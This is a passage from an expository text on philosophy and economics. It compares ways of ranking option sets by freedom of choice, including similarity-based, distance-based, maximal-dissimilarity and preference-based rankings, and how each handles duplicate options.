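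Treating all the copies as a single option makes both axioms true of the example world again. The axioms apply only to distinct options, and {D₁, D₂} would then have only one member, so there would be nothing to compare. Counting options would still be a crude measure, but it would no longer depend on how many labels the modeller uses.

Later rankings are meant to measure how different the options are. Bervoets and Gravel describe one that Pattanaik and Xu published in 2000. It classifies each pair of options as similar or dissimilar, then counts the fewest groups into which a set can be sorted so that all members of a group are similar. L scores 1 before and after every split. The method works less well for near copies. On the lamp with a thousand brightness settings, only neighbouring settings are too close to tell apart. A group can therefore hold at most two settings, so the lamp counts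 as 500 options.

Other economists have used finer measures. Weitzman's starts from numerical distances between the members of a set, and Nehring and Puppe's adds up the values of the attributes that appear in it. Copies of D would have zero distance between them and no attributes of their own, so they would add nothing to either measure. But both measures require precise numbers. Bervoets and Gravel doubt that biologists could agree that a chimpanzee is exactly twice as far from a bee as a trout is from a salmon, though most would agree that the chimpanzee and the bee are farther apart.

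Their own ranking needs only comparisons of this kind. It ranks sets by how much their two most dissimilar members differ. In the example world, B and C differ more than any two copies of D, so H ranks above L however many copies there are. However, a set's other members have no effect on its rank. If walking and taking the train are the most dissimilar ways to travel, having only those two ranks as high as also having a car and a bicycle.

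Bervoets and Gravel suggest breaking such ties by comparing the next most dissimilar pairs, and so on. This gives credit for the car and the bicycle, but it would also do so for copies. They assume that any two options listed separately differ at least slightly, and with the tie-breaking rule every set ranks above any smaller set it contains. {B₁, B₂, C} would then rank above {B, C} even if B₁ and B₂ were copies, so the modeller again has to merge the copies before applying the rule.

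There may be no ranking that handles every case of partial similarity well. Van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, examined several ways of making a freedom ranking sensitive to diversity without relying on anyone's preferences, and found that each led to an impossibility result. The results depended crucially on how one measures the distance between an option and a set. Perfect copies don't raise this difficulty, because the distance between them is zero on any reasonable measure.

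Another approach does rely on preferences, though not necessarily the chooser's. Bervoets and Gravel also apply their ranking after removing every option that no reasonable person would rank first. Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, states the related condition that if freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake, a set offers some of that value whenever rational people may differ about which option is best.

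H easily meets Gustafsson's condition, since one person may prefer B and another C. L meets it after a chosen split only if it can be rational to prefer D₄ to D₇. Anyone who accepts this must also accept that there was already a choice when D was a single state, because one person could have wanted to press button 4 and another button 7.
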